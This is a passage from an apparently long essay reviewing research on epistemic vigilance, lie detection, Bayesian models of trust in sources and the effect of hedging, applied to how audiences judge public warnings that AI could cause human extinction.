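Hearers can also ask what the speaker would lose if the claim turned out to be false. Some animals bear a burden to produce an honest signal, as a peacock does by growing and carrying a large tail. Biologists call this burden a handicap. Talking takes little effort, so human honesty depends more on deterrents, which are penalties for dishonesty, such as losing the trust of friends. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* expects handicaps to make signals more reliable than deterrents do. A deterrent works only if somebody is likely to discover the lie and hold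 the liar to account.

### What confidence costs a speaker

Speakers can stake their reputation on a claim by sounding sure of it. If a shop turns out to be shut, a listener will blame someone who said "I'm certain the shop is open" more than someone who said "I think it might be". Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confidence persuades because it commits the speaker in this way. Hearers have reason to believe a committed speaker, since someone with poor grounds would be foolish to risk the blame.

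In three experiments, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one hesitant. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser. Once they learned that the advice was wrong, they trusted the hesitant adviser more than the confident one.

To test whether people simply resent any adviser whose bad advice they followed, the researchers ran two experiments in which participants chose between advisers who differed in either confidence or competence. Participants followed the more confident or more competent adviser. When the advice proved wrong, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one did. People apparently penalise a speaker more when the speaker's confidence was what persuaded them.

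Hearers also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be confident. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes an eyewitness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger after a car accident because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness identifies the right passenger but is only guessing, because he never saw the person's face. In one experiment, confident speakers who were wrong regained trust if they had strong evidence, and in the other, confident speakers who were right lost trust if their evidence was weak.

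Great confidence can count against a speaker even before anyone knows the outcome. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation itself is highly certain. Few would describe the future of AI as highly certain, so a forecaster who claims certainty about it may lose credibility with the more reflective part of the audience.

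A confident prediction commits the speaker to little when nobody will learn the outcome for decades. Someone who predicts extinction by the end of the century risks little reputation during their career, and if they are right, nobody will be left to give them credit. A prediction about what AI systems will do next year is a stronger commitment. The 2023 statement gives no date or probability, so it would be hard to show that its signatories were wrong.

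### How children choose whom to believe

At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Researchers have used puppets to find out when children begin to judge the speaker as well as the statement.

In 2004, Fabrice Clément, Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris showed three-, four- and five-year-olds two puppets. They told the children that one always gave the right answer and the other gave "some strange answers", and let the children see this for themselves. The four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the reliable puppet over the unreliable one. But when the reliable puppet contradicted something they had seen, they tended to believe what they had seen. A second, similar experiment gave similar results. Michaelian reports these preferences only for the older children, whereas Sperber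 and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that three-year-olds already prefer competent informants.

Olivier Mascaro and Sperber studied benevolence in 2009, in three experiments:

- *A kind or a mean puppet.* Three-year-olds tended to prefer information from the puppet that the researchers had described as kind.
- *A "big liar".* The researchers said that a puppet always told lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true.
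- *A puppet with a motive.* The children heard that a mean puppet did not want them to find a sweet. The older children were better at working out that it would try to mislead them about where the sweet was.

A preference for kind speakers therefore seems to come before an understanding of what a liar does. Around the age of four, children also begin to pass the standard false-belief test, in which they have to predict that a person will act on a belief the child knows is wrong. Experiments that do not rely on language suggest that infants already expect people to act on false beliefs by their second year, so learning that beliefs can be false may not explain why children later become wary of deception. Sperber and colleagues offer two other explanations. Wariness of deception and success on the test may both depend on the development of executive function, the abilities people use to control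 their own thinking. Or children may become wary of deception first, which makes them pay more attention to other people's false beliefs.

Michaelian objects that these experiments do not show that children can detect an untrustworthy speaker. The researchers told the children who was mean, or let them watch a puppet make mistakes, so the children could use evidence about a speaker but did not have to find it themselves. Michaelian adds that people have such direct evidence in only a minority of their interactions.

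This objection to the claim that children can spot liars is fair, but it matters less for public warnings, because journalists and critics often tell the audience who employs a speaker and what the speaker has said before. The audience then has to do roughly what the children did and adjust their trust to what they have learned about the speaker.

### Can vigilance keep speakers honest if people cannot spot lies?

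Adults are poor at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. In a typical experiment, people watch videos of strangers and decide who is telling the truth. They are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Training and experience do little to improve their accuracy. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that even trained observers find it hard to detect lies told by three-year-olds.

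Lies are hard to detect partly because liars give few visible signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij of 46 studies that tested this belief. Liars looked away more than truth-tellers in five studies and less in six, and there was no relationship in the other 35.

Michaelian thinks these findings undermine the evolutionary case for vigilance. He agrees that communication has lasted, but if hearers can barely detect lies, their vigilance cannot be the main reason. He concludes that lies must be rare mainly because lying has drawbacks for the liar. Liars risk punishment and a bad reputation, and most people feel bad about lying because they grew up with a rule against it. Lying also takes mental effort, because a liar has to suppress the truth, keep a story consistent, and watch both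 their own behaviour and the listener's reactions. In his view, vigilance helps only a little, by filtering out a few obvious lies.

Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). He maintains that speakers are honest to a large extent because hearers are vigilant, and that vigilance plays a major role in keeping communication stable. The 2010 article had already suggested that vigilant hearers leave speakers with fewer situations in which lying benefits them, so speakers lie less often. If so, the rarity of lies is not evidence against vigilance. Similarly, a shop may have few thefts because its customers are honest or because it has a good security guard.

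The two sides also mean different things by "vigilance". Michaelian counts only the ability to detect a lie as the speaker tells it. He accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from what others tell them, but he calls this normal sensitivity to evidence. Sperber and colleagues include keeping track of who has been reliable. By their definition, much of Michaelian's own explanation depends on vigilance, because a liar risks punishment only if hearers find out, remember and care.

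Even some of the mental effort of lying in Michaelian's account depends on vigilant hearers. A liar has to keep the story consistent because somebody might notice a contradiction, and watch the listener because the listener might doubt it. But a liar might have to make an effort to suppress the truth even with a completely gullible audience.

Michaelian admits that direct studies of how often people lie are too limited to be conclusive, so he also infers that lies are rare from the fact that communication survives even though hearers cannot detect lies. This inference works only if no other form of vigilance protects hearers, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

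It is still unclear how honest people would be if they expected nobody to check what they said. They should still mostly tell the truth if the effort and discomfort of lying are what keep them honest, but they should lie more if they are honest mainly because hearers are vigilant. The results of a test would be hard to interpret, because people who grew up among vigilant hearers may stay honest out of habit when nobody is checking.

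This dispute is about lies, and Michaelian deliberately leaves open how well people judge competence. Most of the evidence on lie detection therefore has little bearing on whether the public can recognise an honest expert who is mistaken.

### Truth-default theory

Michaelian draws on the work of Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who studies why people are so bad at detecting lies. Levine and his colleagues found that people are "truth-biased", meaning that they tend to judge a message honest whether or not it is. This bias makes them more accurate when most messages are honest. Someone who believes every statement will be right half the time in a laboratory where half the statements are lies, but 90 per cent of the time in a community where only one in ten is a lie.

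Levine explains the few percentage points above chance by supposing that a small number of people are transparent liars, whom almost anyone can detect, while most others lie without giving themselves away. If hearers believed everyone except the transparent liars, and half of all statements were lies, they would reach 54 per cent accuracy with only 8 per cent of the lies coming from transparent liars, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.08) = 0.54. This would explain why observers differ so little in their ability to detect lies, while liars differ much more in how easy they are to detect.

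According to Levine's truth-default theory, people ordinarily presume honesty without considering the alternative, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie. This appears to contradict Sperber and colleagues, who think that nobody could notice such a prompt without already being vigilant. Michaelian answers that the ordinary attention people need to follow a speaker is enough for them to notice strange behaviour, such as sudden nervousness, without any separate background monitoring.

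Both theories predict that people will mostly trust others and occasionally be suspicious, so the theories are hard to tell apart by what people end up believing. They differ about what happens in the mind before suspicion arises. This difference matters little in practice for a public warning from someone who may profit from it, since an obvious motive should make hearers wary under either theory.

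### First impressions and second-hand reputations

Sperber and colleagues concede that people often judge speakers on very little evidence. In a 2006 experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants rated strangers' faces after seeing them for either a tenth of a second or as long as they liked. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73 for trustworthiness, 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for competence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People evidently form an impression of trustworthiness almost at once, and a longer look often does not change it much.

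The experiment measured whether these impressions were stable, not whether they were correct. Michaelian points out that people tend to trust adults with babyish faces, though there seems to be no reason to think such adults are more honest. Sperber and colleagues suggest that first impressions may have some basis, because people who care about their long-term reputation may adopt a general policy of honesty that shows in their behaviour. Michaelian replies that most people are honest most of the time, so there is little variation in honesty to detect, and that nobody has shown that first impressions track this variation. He has the stronger case here, since Sperber and colleagues offer the policy of honesty only as a possibility.

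Reputation can correct a mistaken first impression, but it can also be unreliable. In a small group, many people know from experience whether someone is reliable, and they share what they know through gossip. A reputation in a large society spreads mostly among people who have never dealt with the person. Sperber and colleagues observe that people often accept and repeat a reputation only because others do.

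A widely shared opinion is good evidence only if people formed it independently. Suppose each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a scientist is competent. Ten endorsements would multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of the ten people were only repeating the first, the odds should just double. Hearers might notice the repetition if all ten were in the same room, but they are much less likely to notice it in a whole population. Sperber and colleagues therefore describe vigilance on this scale as "short-sighted". They add that reputations can become inflated as they spread, until people defer more to a famous authority than to anyone whose reliability they have checked for themselves.

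The same caution applies to signatures on a public statement, because readers usually cannot tell why each person signed. A hundred signatories who each studied the risk and reached the same conclusion provide much stronger evidence than a hundred who signed because they admired the first few names.

Institutions can do some of the checking that individuals cannot. Doctors, judges, accountants and professors have to demonstrate their expertise to more expert people, and many professions punish anyone who falsely claims to be qualified. In science, reviewers also examine the claims themselves before a journal publishes them. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that such procedures can be inadequate or corrupt, and that a whole field may be full of errors. Reviewers who know who wrote a paper also often let the author's reputation influence their judgement of it.

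A certificate is also evidence of competence only in the subject the examiners tested. A doctorate in computer science shows that other computer scientists judged someone's research to be sound. No comparable examination exists for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction, so hearers have to decide how much weight to give a qualification in a related subject.

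## How an implausible claim lowers trust in the speaker

Hearers can assess a speaker's qualifications before the speaker says anything, and that assessment affects whether they believe a claim, but the claim may also change the assessment. A patient who trusts a specialist nurse will probably believe her when she recommends plenty of fluids for a bad cough. If she recommends valium, the patient may become slightly more willing to believe that valium helps, but less sure that she knows her job.

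Philosophers have worked out how large both changes should be for a rational hearer. Their Bayesian models use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

### The Bovens–Hartmann model

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, wanted to know how far a scientist should believe a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. Psychologists have since applied their model to human speakers. It needs three numbers:

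- *h* is the hearer's prior for the claim.
- *r* is the hearer's trust, meaning the probability that the speaker is reliable.
- *a* is the chance that an unreliable speaker would make the same claim.

For simplicity, the model treats a speaker as either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A reliable speaker makes the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable speaker makes it with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. The hearer does not know which kind of speaker this is.

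There are then two ways in which the hearer could have come to hear the claim. Either the speaker is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability *hr*, or the speaker is unreliable and made the claim anyway, which has probability (1 − *r*)*a*. Trust after the report is the first probability as a share of the total:

trust after = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

If the speaker is reliable, the claim is certainly true. If not, the report carries no information and the claim keeps its prior probability. Putting the two cases together gives:

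belief after = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a hearer gives a claim a 2 per cent chance of being true (*h*), is 70 per cent sure that the speaker is reliable (*r*), and thinks an unreliable speaker would have a 50 per cent chance of making the claim whether or not it is true (*a*). Then *hr* is 0.014 and (1 − *r*)*a* is 0.15, for a total of 0.164. Belief in the claim rises from 0.02 to 0.017/0.164, or about 0.10, and trust in the speaker falls from 0.70 to 0.014/0.164, or about 0.09.

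The results change a great deal with the prior and with *a*. Trust starts at 0.7 in every row of this table:

| Prior (h) | Chance that an unreliable speaker would say it (a) | Belief after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

When a claim has a low prior probability, a hearer's belief in it ends up close to their trust in the speaker, because the claim is unlikely to be true unless the speaker is reliable. That belief already reflects the fall in trust, so discounting the claim again because the speaker now seems less reliable would count the same doubt twice.

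A good reputation raises belief in an implausible claim less than one might expect. With a prior of 0.02 and *a* at 0.5, a hearer who was 95 per cent sure of the speaker would raise their belief only to 0.44. They would have to be 99 per cent sure to reach 0.80.

These formulas apply to flat assertions, in which the speaker in effect gives the claim a probability of 1. This makes the plausibility gap as wide as it can be for a given prior. Saying only that extinction is possible is a different claim, and most hearers would give it a higher prior.

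### Claims that unreliable people often make

The formula for trust is simpler when written as odds. The report multiplies the odds that the speaker is reliable by *h*/*a*, so trust falls when *h* is below *a*, rises when *h* is above *a*, and stays the same when they are equal. In the first example, the odds start at 7 to 3 and the multiplier is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04.

A claim can be very improbable without lowering trust in the speaker. Before a friend tells you her telephone number, the chance that it is that particular number is tiny. But someone inventing a number would be just as unlikely to come up with it, so you have no reason to doubt her. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong*, put the dividing line between an expected and an unexpected answer at 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question it is one half.

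A prophecy of doom is nearly the opposite case. If a hearer thinks that cranks and attention-seekers predict the end of the world all the time, *a* is high and the prediction does little to distinguish a reliable speaker from an unreliable one. When *a* is 0.95, belief rises only from 0.02 to 0.07, and trust falls to 0.05. Claveau models the limiting case, in which a biased source gives a positive report whatever the truth, according to an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science.

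The value of *a* also depends on who is speaking. If the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, a hearer who expects dishonest executives to play down the dangers of their products will give *a* a low value and find the warning more convincing, while a hearer who sees such warnings as marketing will give it a high value. Two people could therefore agree about AI and about how honest executives are in general, and still react very differently to the warning.

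Adding more warnings can even reduce belief. Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument that scientists barely trust and that, if faulty, gives positive readings most of the time. The scientists use it to test two consequences of a hypothesis, each of which would support the hypothesis only weakly. A second positive reading can leave them less confident in the hypothesis than they were after the first, because it makes the instrument seem more likely to be faulty. Similarly, listeners may become less convinced that a catastrophe is coming when a speaker treats every item of news as a further sign of it.

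The basic model assumes that the speaker's reliability has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. This may be wrong for AI, because a hearer who thinks the whole field is overhyped has the same reason to doubt the claim and the experts. Bovens and Hartmann found that when *h* and *a* are both low, such a link makes a positive report more convincing than it would be without the link.

### When distrust turns a claim around

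In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a speaker is at worst uninformative, so hearing a claim may barely raise a listener's belief in it, but never lowers it. This matches Mercier's view that someone who hears an incredible figure for the length of the Nile should, at worst, ignore it.

In a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, hearing a claim can lower the hearer's belief in it. The hearer assigns a probability to each level of speaker reliability, from always right to always wrong. If a speaker is wrong about yes-or-no questions more often than not, a "yes" from them is evidence for "no." Collins and colleagues, including Olsson, call this "anti-reliability." They give the example of a used-car dealer who says one car is better than another, which a customer takes as a reason to prefer the second car.

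Suppose a hearer thinks a claim has a 0.2 chance of being true and expects the speaker to be right only 30 per cent of the time. The chance that the claim is true and the speaker makes it is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The chance that it is false and the speaker makes it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Once the speaker makes the claim, the hearer's belief in it falls from 0.2 to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

If people reason like this, groups that distrust each other could move further apart whenever they exchange evidence. Collins and colleagues report that this typically happens in computer simulations of societies whose members follow the Olsson–Angere model.

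### Experiments on belief and trust

Collins and colleagues tested both models in five experiments. In the first, participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. One claim recommended either drinking plenty or taking valium for a cough, and it came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In the second experiment, other participants rated Michael's reliability before and after hearing what he said. Both groups came largely from email lists at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers repeated both experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

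The ranges in the table contain the true average change with 95 per cent probability, according to the researchers' analysis.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating | Average change | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99 | Belief, reliable source | +1.84 | 1.37 to 2.30 |
| 1a | 99 | Belief, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.15 to −0.29 |
| 1b | 131 | Trust, expected claim | +0.45 | 0.18 to 0.74 |
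| 1b | 131 | Trust, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −1.43 to −0.80 |
| 2a | 79 | Belief, reliable source | +2.23 | 1.76 to 2.70 |
| 2a | 79 | Belief, unreliable source | −1.73 | −2.28 to −1.18 |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, expected claim | +0.51 | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, unexpected claim | −0.20 | −0.64 to 0.22 |

The last row matters most here. Experiment 2b neither confirmed nor ruled out that unexpected claims lower trust. One possible reason is that the claims were less surprising to people on Mechanical Turk, who rated them 4.31 out of 10 on average before learning the source, compared with 2.96 among the first participants. Another is that half of the conditions used unreliable sources, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, whom participants may have trusted too little for their trust to fall much further.

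Belief in a claim fell when the source was unreliable, which the Olsson–Angere model allows and the Bovens–Hartmann model does not. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks for anti-reliability, which means treating a source's claim as evidence of the opposite. People who read a claim with no source may assume it comes from a respectable one, such as a textbook. Learning that it came from a drug addict would remove that support, so their rating would fall even if they merely considered the addict's word worthless.

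Experiment 3 did not ask participants about reliability. The 416 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, read about a speaker who made an expected or unexpected claim and later made a second, neutral one. Michael, for instance, recommended either fluids (expected) or valium (unexpected) for a cough and later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated only the second claim. They found it 0.64 points more convincing when the first claim had been expected (95 per cent range 0.24 to 1.05). A third group, who saw only the neutral claim, rated it 0.56 points higher than the unexpected-claim group did and 0.09 points lower than the expected-claim group did. The researchers considered neither comparison conclusive, but the pattern suggests that a surprising claim lowers a speaker's credibility more than an expected claim raises it.

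The participants trusted speakers less after hearing them say something that seemed unlikely, even though nobody had told them that any of the claims were false. This affected how they judged the speaker's next claim. An expert who makes one startling claim about AI may therefore find it harder to persuade the same audience of a more ordinary one.

### When other speakers agree

Trust lost in this way can return if other people independently make the same claim. With the figures from the first worked example, trust in the first speaker falls from 0.70 to 0.09, then recovers to 0.33 if a second independent speaker agrees and to 0.65 if a third does. Belief in the claim rises from 0.02 to 0.10 after the first speaker, 0.40 after the second and 0.79 after the third.

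Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in trust in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants estimated the chance of a British stock market crash within six months and the reliability of economists. They then read that an economist was "completely certain" a crash would come. This made them think a crash was more likely, but they trusted the economist less. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first recovered, though she had said nothing further.

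The economist may have lost some of that trust because she claimed complete certainty, and no one can be certain about the stock market. But participants also read about biologists who were just as certain that Norway's salmon population would grow, which most people already thought likely, and trust in the biologists rose slightly.

At the end of the first experiment, participants learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same economic theories. Participants' belief in the economists' claim and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell further when the school had a bad reputation. Participants had evidently given the economists credit for agreeing independently, and withdrew some of it when the agreement seemed to have a common cause. Signatories of an AI warning who share a background or a theory could lose credibility in the same way, even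 if each thought about the risk independently.

### Does hedging protect a reputation?

A speaker who expects disbelief can hedge, for example by saying "I suspect that" before the claim. This should help, because hearers are likely to find a weaker claim less implausible. Hedging also reduces the speaker's commitment, which *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* compares to a bet on the truth of the claim. The theorist McCready has argued that hedges exist partly to protect reputations, because without them honest mistakes would gradually make cooperation impossible.

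Collins and Hahn ran six experiments on whether hedging an implausible claim protects trust in the speaker, and found no clear evidence that it does. In the first four, which included 599 people after exclusions, reliable speakers such as a nurse made implausible claims. Some stated the claim outright, while others began with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". Trust fell in every case. Across the four experiments combined, the results were at least six times as likely if hedging made no difference as if it did. When asked, participants rated the hedged claims as much weaker, so they had noticed the hedges.

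The last two experiments used 20 new scenarios and a reliability scale from 0 to 100. One group read only about the speaker and the situation, and the others also read the claim. In Experiment 6, participants who had read the claim then learned that it was wrong.

| What the speaker said | Trust, truth unknown (Experiment 5, 203 people) | Trust, claim proved wrong (Experiment 6, 204 people) |
|---|---|---|
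| Nothing | 74 | 77 |
| The claim, without a hedge | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that …" | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think …" | 49 | 30 |

An implausible claim lowered trust in the speaker by about 24 points before anyone knew whether it was true, nearly half the drop when the claim proved wrong. The longer hedge may have helped a little in Experiment 6, but the margins of error overlap.

This appears to conflict with Vullioud and colleagues' finding that confident advisers lose more trust than hesitant ones when their advice is wrong. But participants in that study could compare a confident adviser with a hesitant one, whereas each of Collins and Hahn's participants saw only one kind of wording. Collins and Hahn suggest that hedging may work only when hearers notice a contrast, as when someone asks "Are you sure?" and the speaker answers "Well, I suspect so." Vullioud and colleagues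 also did not set out to use implausible advice, and people may forgive a hesitant speaker for a wrong guess only if it seemed reasonable.

Hedging may also affect judgements of competence and benevolence differently, and a single rating of reliability would hide this. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* reports that hedges made speakers seem less knowledgeable whatever their level of authority. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research and rated the scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own study. Those scientists explained what was uncertain and why, which is more informative than "I might be wrong".

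The speakers in Collins and Hahn's study gave no evidence for their claims and did not acknowledge that the claims were surprising. The researchers suspect that doing either might reduce the loss of trust. If so, an AI scientist would do better to explain why an extinction warning deserves attention than to soften its wording. Softening could also make the warning less effective. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that politeness calls for mild language, but alerting the public to a hazard may take strong language.

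### Bayesian hearers and vigilant hearers

In both the Bayesian models and vigilance theory, hearers judge the claim and the speaker together and may revise their opinion of either. Collins and Hahn describe the models as a form of epistemic vigilance.

The two accounts differ on what hearers do when a trusted source contradicts their beliefs. When Lucy contradicts what the hearer believes about Gil, Sperber and colleagues expect the hearer either to give up the old belief or to trust Lucy less, while a Bayesian hearer does some of both. Madsen and colleagues' results fit the Bayesian prediction, since average belief in the crash rose while average trust in the economist fell. But the same averages could arise if some participants mainly changed their minds about the crash and others mainly about the economist.

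Bovens and Hartmann's model does not distinguish competence from benevolence. They designed it for instruments, which have no interests, and it combines every cause of unreliability in a single number. The cause matters for a human speaker because an incompetent person's errors may point in any direction, while a dishonest person tends to say whatever serves their purposes. A hearer can represent this by giving *a* a higher value for claims that would benefit the speaker, but the model provides no way to identify those claims.

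The Bayesian models also don't explain why people check what they hear. They describe how beliefs should change, and the same equations would apply to a thermometer or to a go-between who passes on someone else's warning. Vigilance theory offers an evolutionary reason for the checks and predicts that people will use quick, easy ones, which may depart from Bayes' rule. So even if the equations match people's ratings well, that isn't evidence that the checks evolved to guard against deception.

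Judging speakers by whether their claims seem likely can mislead even a hearer who follows the equations perfectly. A hearer whose prior is badly wrong will lose trust in the people who are right and gain trust in those who share the mistake. Waiting to see whether a speaker's claims come true avoids this problem, as Collins and Hahn point out, but it doesn't help with a warning of extinction.

The models do not explain where priors come from either. Collins and colleagues acknowledge this for a source's initial reliability, and it is just as true of the claim. Vigilance theory offers a partial explanation, that the prior comes from whatever beliefs the claim brings to mind. Madsen and colleagues told their participants that the historical chance of a crash within six months was 5 per cent, yet the average estimate in the first experiment was 32 per cent. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, if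 hearers consider an economist 60 per cent likely to be reliable and *a* is 0.5, predicting a crash would reduce their trust to 0.49 with a prior of 0.32, but to 0.13 with a prior of 0.05.

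## Implausible claims that people accept anyway

People's tendency to reject claims that clash with their existing beliefs, known as the plausibility check, looks weak because many such claims have spread widely. Billions of people hold religious beliefs that conflict with everyday experience. Millions of Americans have told pollsters they believe Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats abused children at a Washington pizzeria. Most people who went to school accept that they share an ancestor with oak trees.

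Vigilance theorists mainly reply that people can accept a claim without treating it as they treat ordinary facts.

### Beliefs that guide action and beliefs that do not

Sperber distinguished intuitive beliefs from reflective ones in 1997. An intuitive belief guides action and feeling directly, as perception does. Someone who believes a car is coming stays on the pavement without thinking about it. People hold a reflective belief explicitly, perhaps with great confidence, but it has little effect on their behaviour. In Sperber's account, they accept it because of another belief, such as "the priest says so" or "scientists have shown it". They can repeat a reflective belief and argue for it, but it does not combine freely with the rest of what they know.

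Mercier illustrated the difference in his interview with 80,000 Hours. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents, and has good evidence of serious wrongdoing, will usually keep quiet for fear of losing their job or even their life. But people who believe that the CIA orchestrated the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to say so openly, and don't expect to be killed for it by an organisation they describe as all-powerful and evil.

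The contrast is suggestive, but openness has other explanations. An employee may be the only witness and therefore worth silencing, while someone who repeats a famous accusation may reasonably assume that the CIA will not bother with one accuser among millions.

Mercier also cites a case where fear of reprisal matters less. In 1969 a rumour spread through Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping local girls and selling them into slavery. Some people stopped and stared at the shops, but did not raid them or demand that the police act. Religious belief can be similarly detached from everyday reasoning. The psychologist Justin Barrett found that people who profess belief in an all-knowing God often reason about him as though his attention were limited.

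Some false beliefs are intuitive rather than reflective, and the plausibility check offers no protection against false claims that fit the hearer's intuitions. Shortly before George Washington died, doctors drained about two and a half litres of his blood, roughly half of what an adult has. Mercier argues that bloodletting spread because it sounds right, not because patients deferred to ancient Greek and Roman physicians. About a third of the world's cultures have practised it, including many that never heard of those physicians, and people in many places try to draw something out of a sick body.

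### When vigilance relaxes

People have little reason to check a claim that cannot matter to them, as Sperber and colleagues argued about the Hopi words in Gilbert's experiment. A belief about who secretly runs the world may matter just as little in practice, because the person who accepts it can still go to work and pay the bills.

A belief can also bring social benefits. Mercier suggests that conspiracy theories attract people who feel they lack the status they deserve. Believing the Earth is flat gives them companions and the thrill of thinking they know something every scientist has missed.

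Some groups may value a belief partly because it is absurd. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer uses "burning bridges" to describe making statements so offensive or silly that they cut the speaker off from everyone else. The group can then trust the speaker because he or she has nowhere else to go. Mercier gives a similar explanation for a North Korean official who announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport. Since every courtier praises a dictator, a courtier can stand out by saying something that makes even the other flatterers wince. Mercier acknowledges that both explanations are hypothetical.

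He infers that argument will do little to change beliefs that people adopted for social reasons, and that they are more likely to leave a group that shares those beliefs if they can find status and companionship elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the chatbot experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which facts and evidence weakened conspiracy beliefs even among people who considered them important to their identity. Social rewards may help sustain these beliefs, but many believers evidently care about the facts too.

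For most people, agreeing that AI could end humanity requires no change in how they live. They may therefore accept the claim without checking it carefully, and drop it just as easily.

### Gurus and half-understood ideas

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a trusted nurse who recommends valium for a cough loses credibility. But religious and intellectual leaders say much stranger things and often gain followers. Sperber's explanation is that the followers only half understand what their leaders say.

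A hearer can tell that a claim contradicts their beliefs only if the claim has a definite meaning. Everyone knows what it means to take valium, so the nurse's advice can conflict with what a patient knows about coughs. It is much less clear what it would mean for God to be three persons and one being. A believer can accept on the Church's authority that the sentence expresses some truth, while leaving open what that truth is. Because the sentence then conflicts with no particular belief, it gives the believer no reason to trust the Church less.

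Obscurity can add to a guru's authority. A reader who already admires a philosopher will assume that a baffling sentence is worth interpreting. The reader then credits the philosopher with any interesting meaning they find, or concludes that the thought was too deep if they find none. Seeing other admirers who seem to understand encourages the reader to keep trying.

Leaving a claim's meaning open protects trust in the person who made it. A prophet who gives a date for the end of the world loses that protection, because the date can turn out to be wrong. Extinction is easy to understand, but someone who trusts Geoffrey Hinton can leave open how AI would cause it and what "risk" means. That makes it easier to agree with him without working out what would follow if he were right.

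The *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not generally gullible but argues that Mercier underestimates successful deception. It draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh's account of shamans, who compete to convince others that they can influence uncontrollable events such as illness. The reviewer thinks sceptical audiences have pushed shamans towards more elaborate performances. If so, vigilance would help to explain why some deceptions are so impressive, but it would not ensure that the resulting beliefs were harmless to those who held them.

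### How people come to accept counterintuitive science

Many people accept scientific claims reflectively too. Philosopher Neil Levy's *Belief and the failure to act or infer* cites research by Andrew Shtulman showing that even people who have studied some evolution in college tend to reason in ways that conflict with it. They may know little more than that all life descends from a common ancestor.

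Such acceptance depends on trust in scientists. People cannot base that trust on a thorough knowledge of science because they don't have it, as Mercier (2025) noted in slides for the International Science Council. In *The rational impression account of trust in science*, he and the cognitive scientist Jan Pfänder argue that people can trust science rationally without understanding much of it. They encounter a finding that impresses them, infer that the people who made it must be competent, and keep that impression after they have forgotten the finding.

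*Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, by Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, reports two experiments with a total of 696 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, impressive findings made participants think more highly of the scientists behind them. The paper proposes that people keep this trust in the scientists after forgetting the findings. This is almost the reverse of what Hovland and Weiss observed in students, who remembered the content but lost its link with the source.

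Pfänder and Mercier (2025), in *The French trust more the sciences they perceive as precise and consensual*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,012 people in France. Respondents trusted researchers in biology and physics more than those in climate science, economics or sociology. They tended to place more trust in disciplines whose findings they considered more precise and whose researchers they thought agreed more. The results are correlational, so people may also see a discipline as precise and consensual because they already trust it.

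These findings are compatible with the evidence that surprising claims lower trust. Someone who made up the age of a rock would be unlikely to arrive at the same precise figure that several independent laboratories report. A strange but precise result can therefore increase trust in scientists when they agree on it. The 2023 statement on AI contains no precise result, and experts disagree about the risk it describes, so such a warning gains little trust from precision or agreement.

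### Why warnings of danger may be easier to believe

People may believe an implausible claim more readily if it warns of danger. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) expect natural selection to have made people readier to believe warnings than claims about benefits. A person who ignores a true warning about a poisonous plant may die, while one who believes a false warning only misses a meal. With a tip about something good to eat, neither mistake is reliably worse. The researchers compare this bias to a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire.

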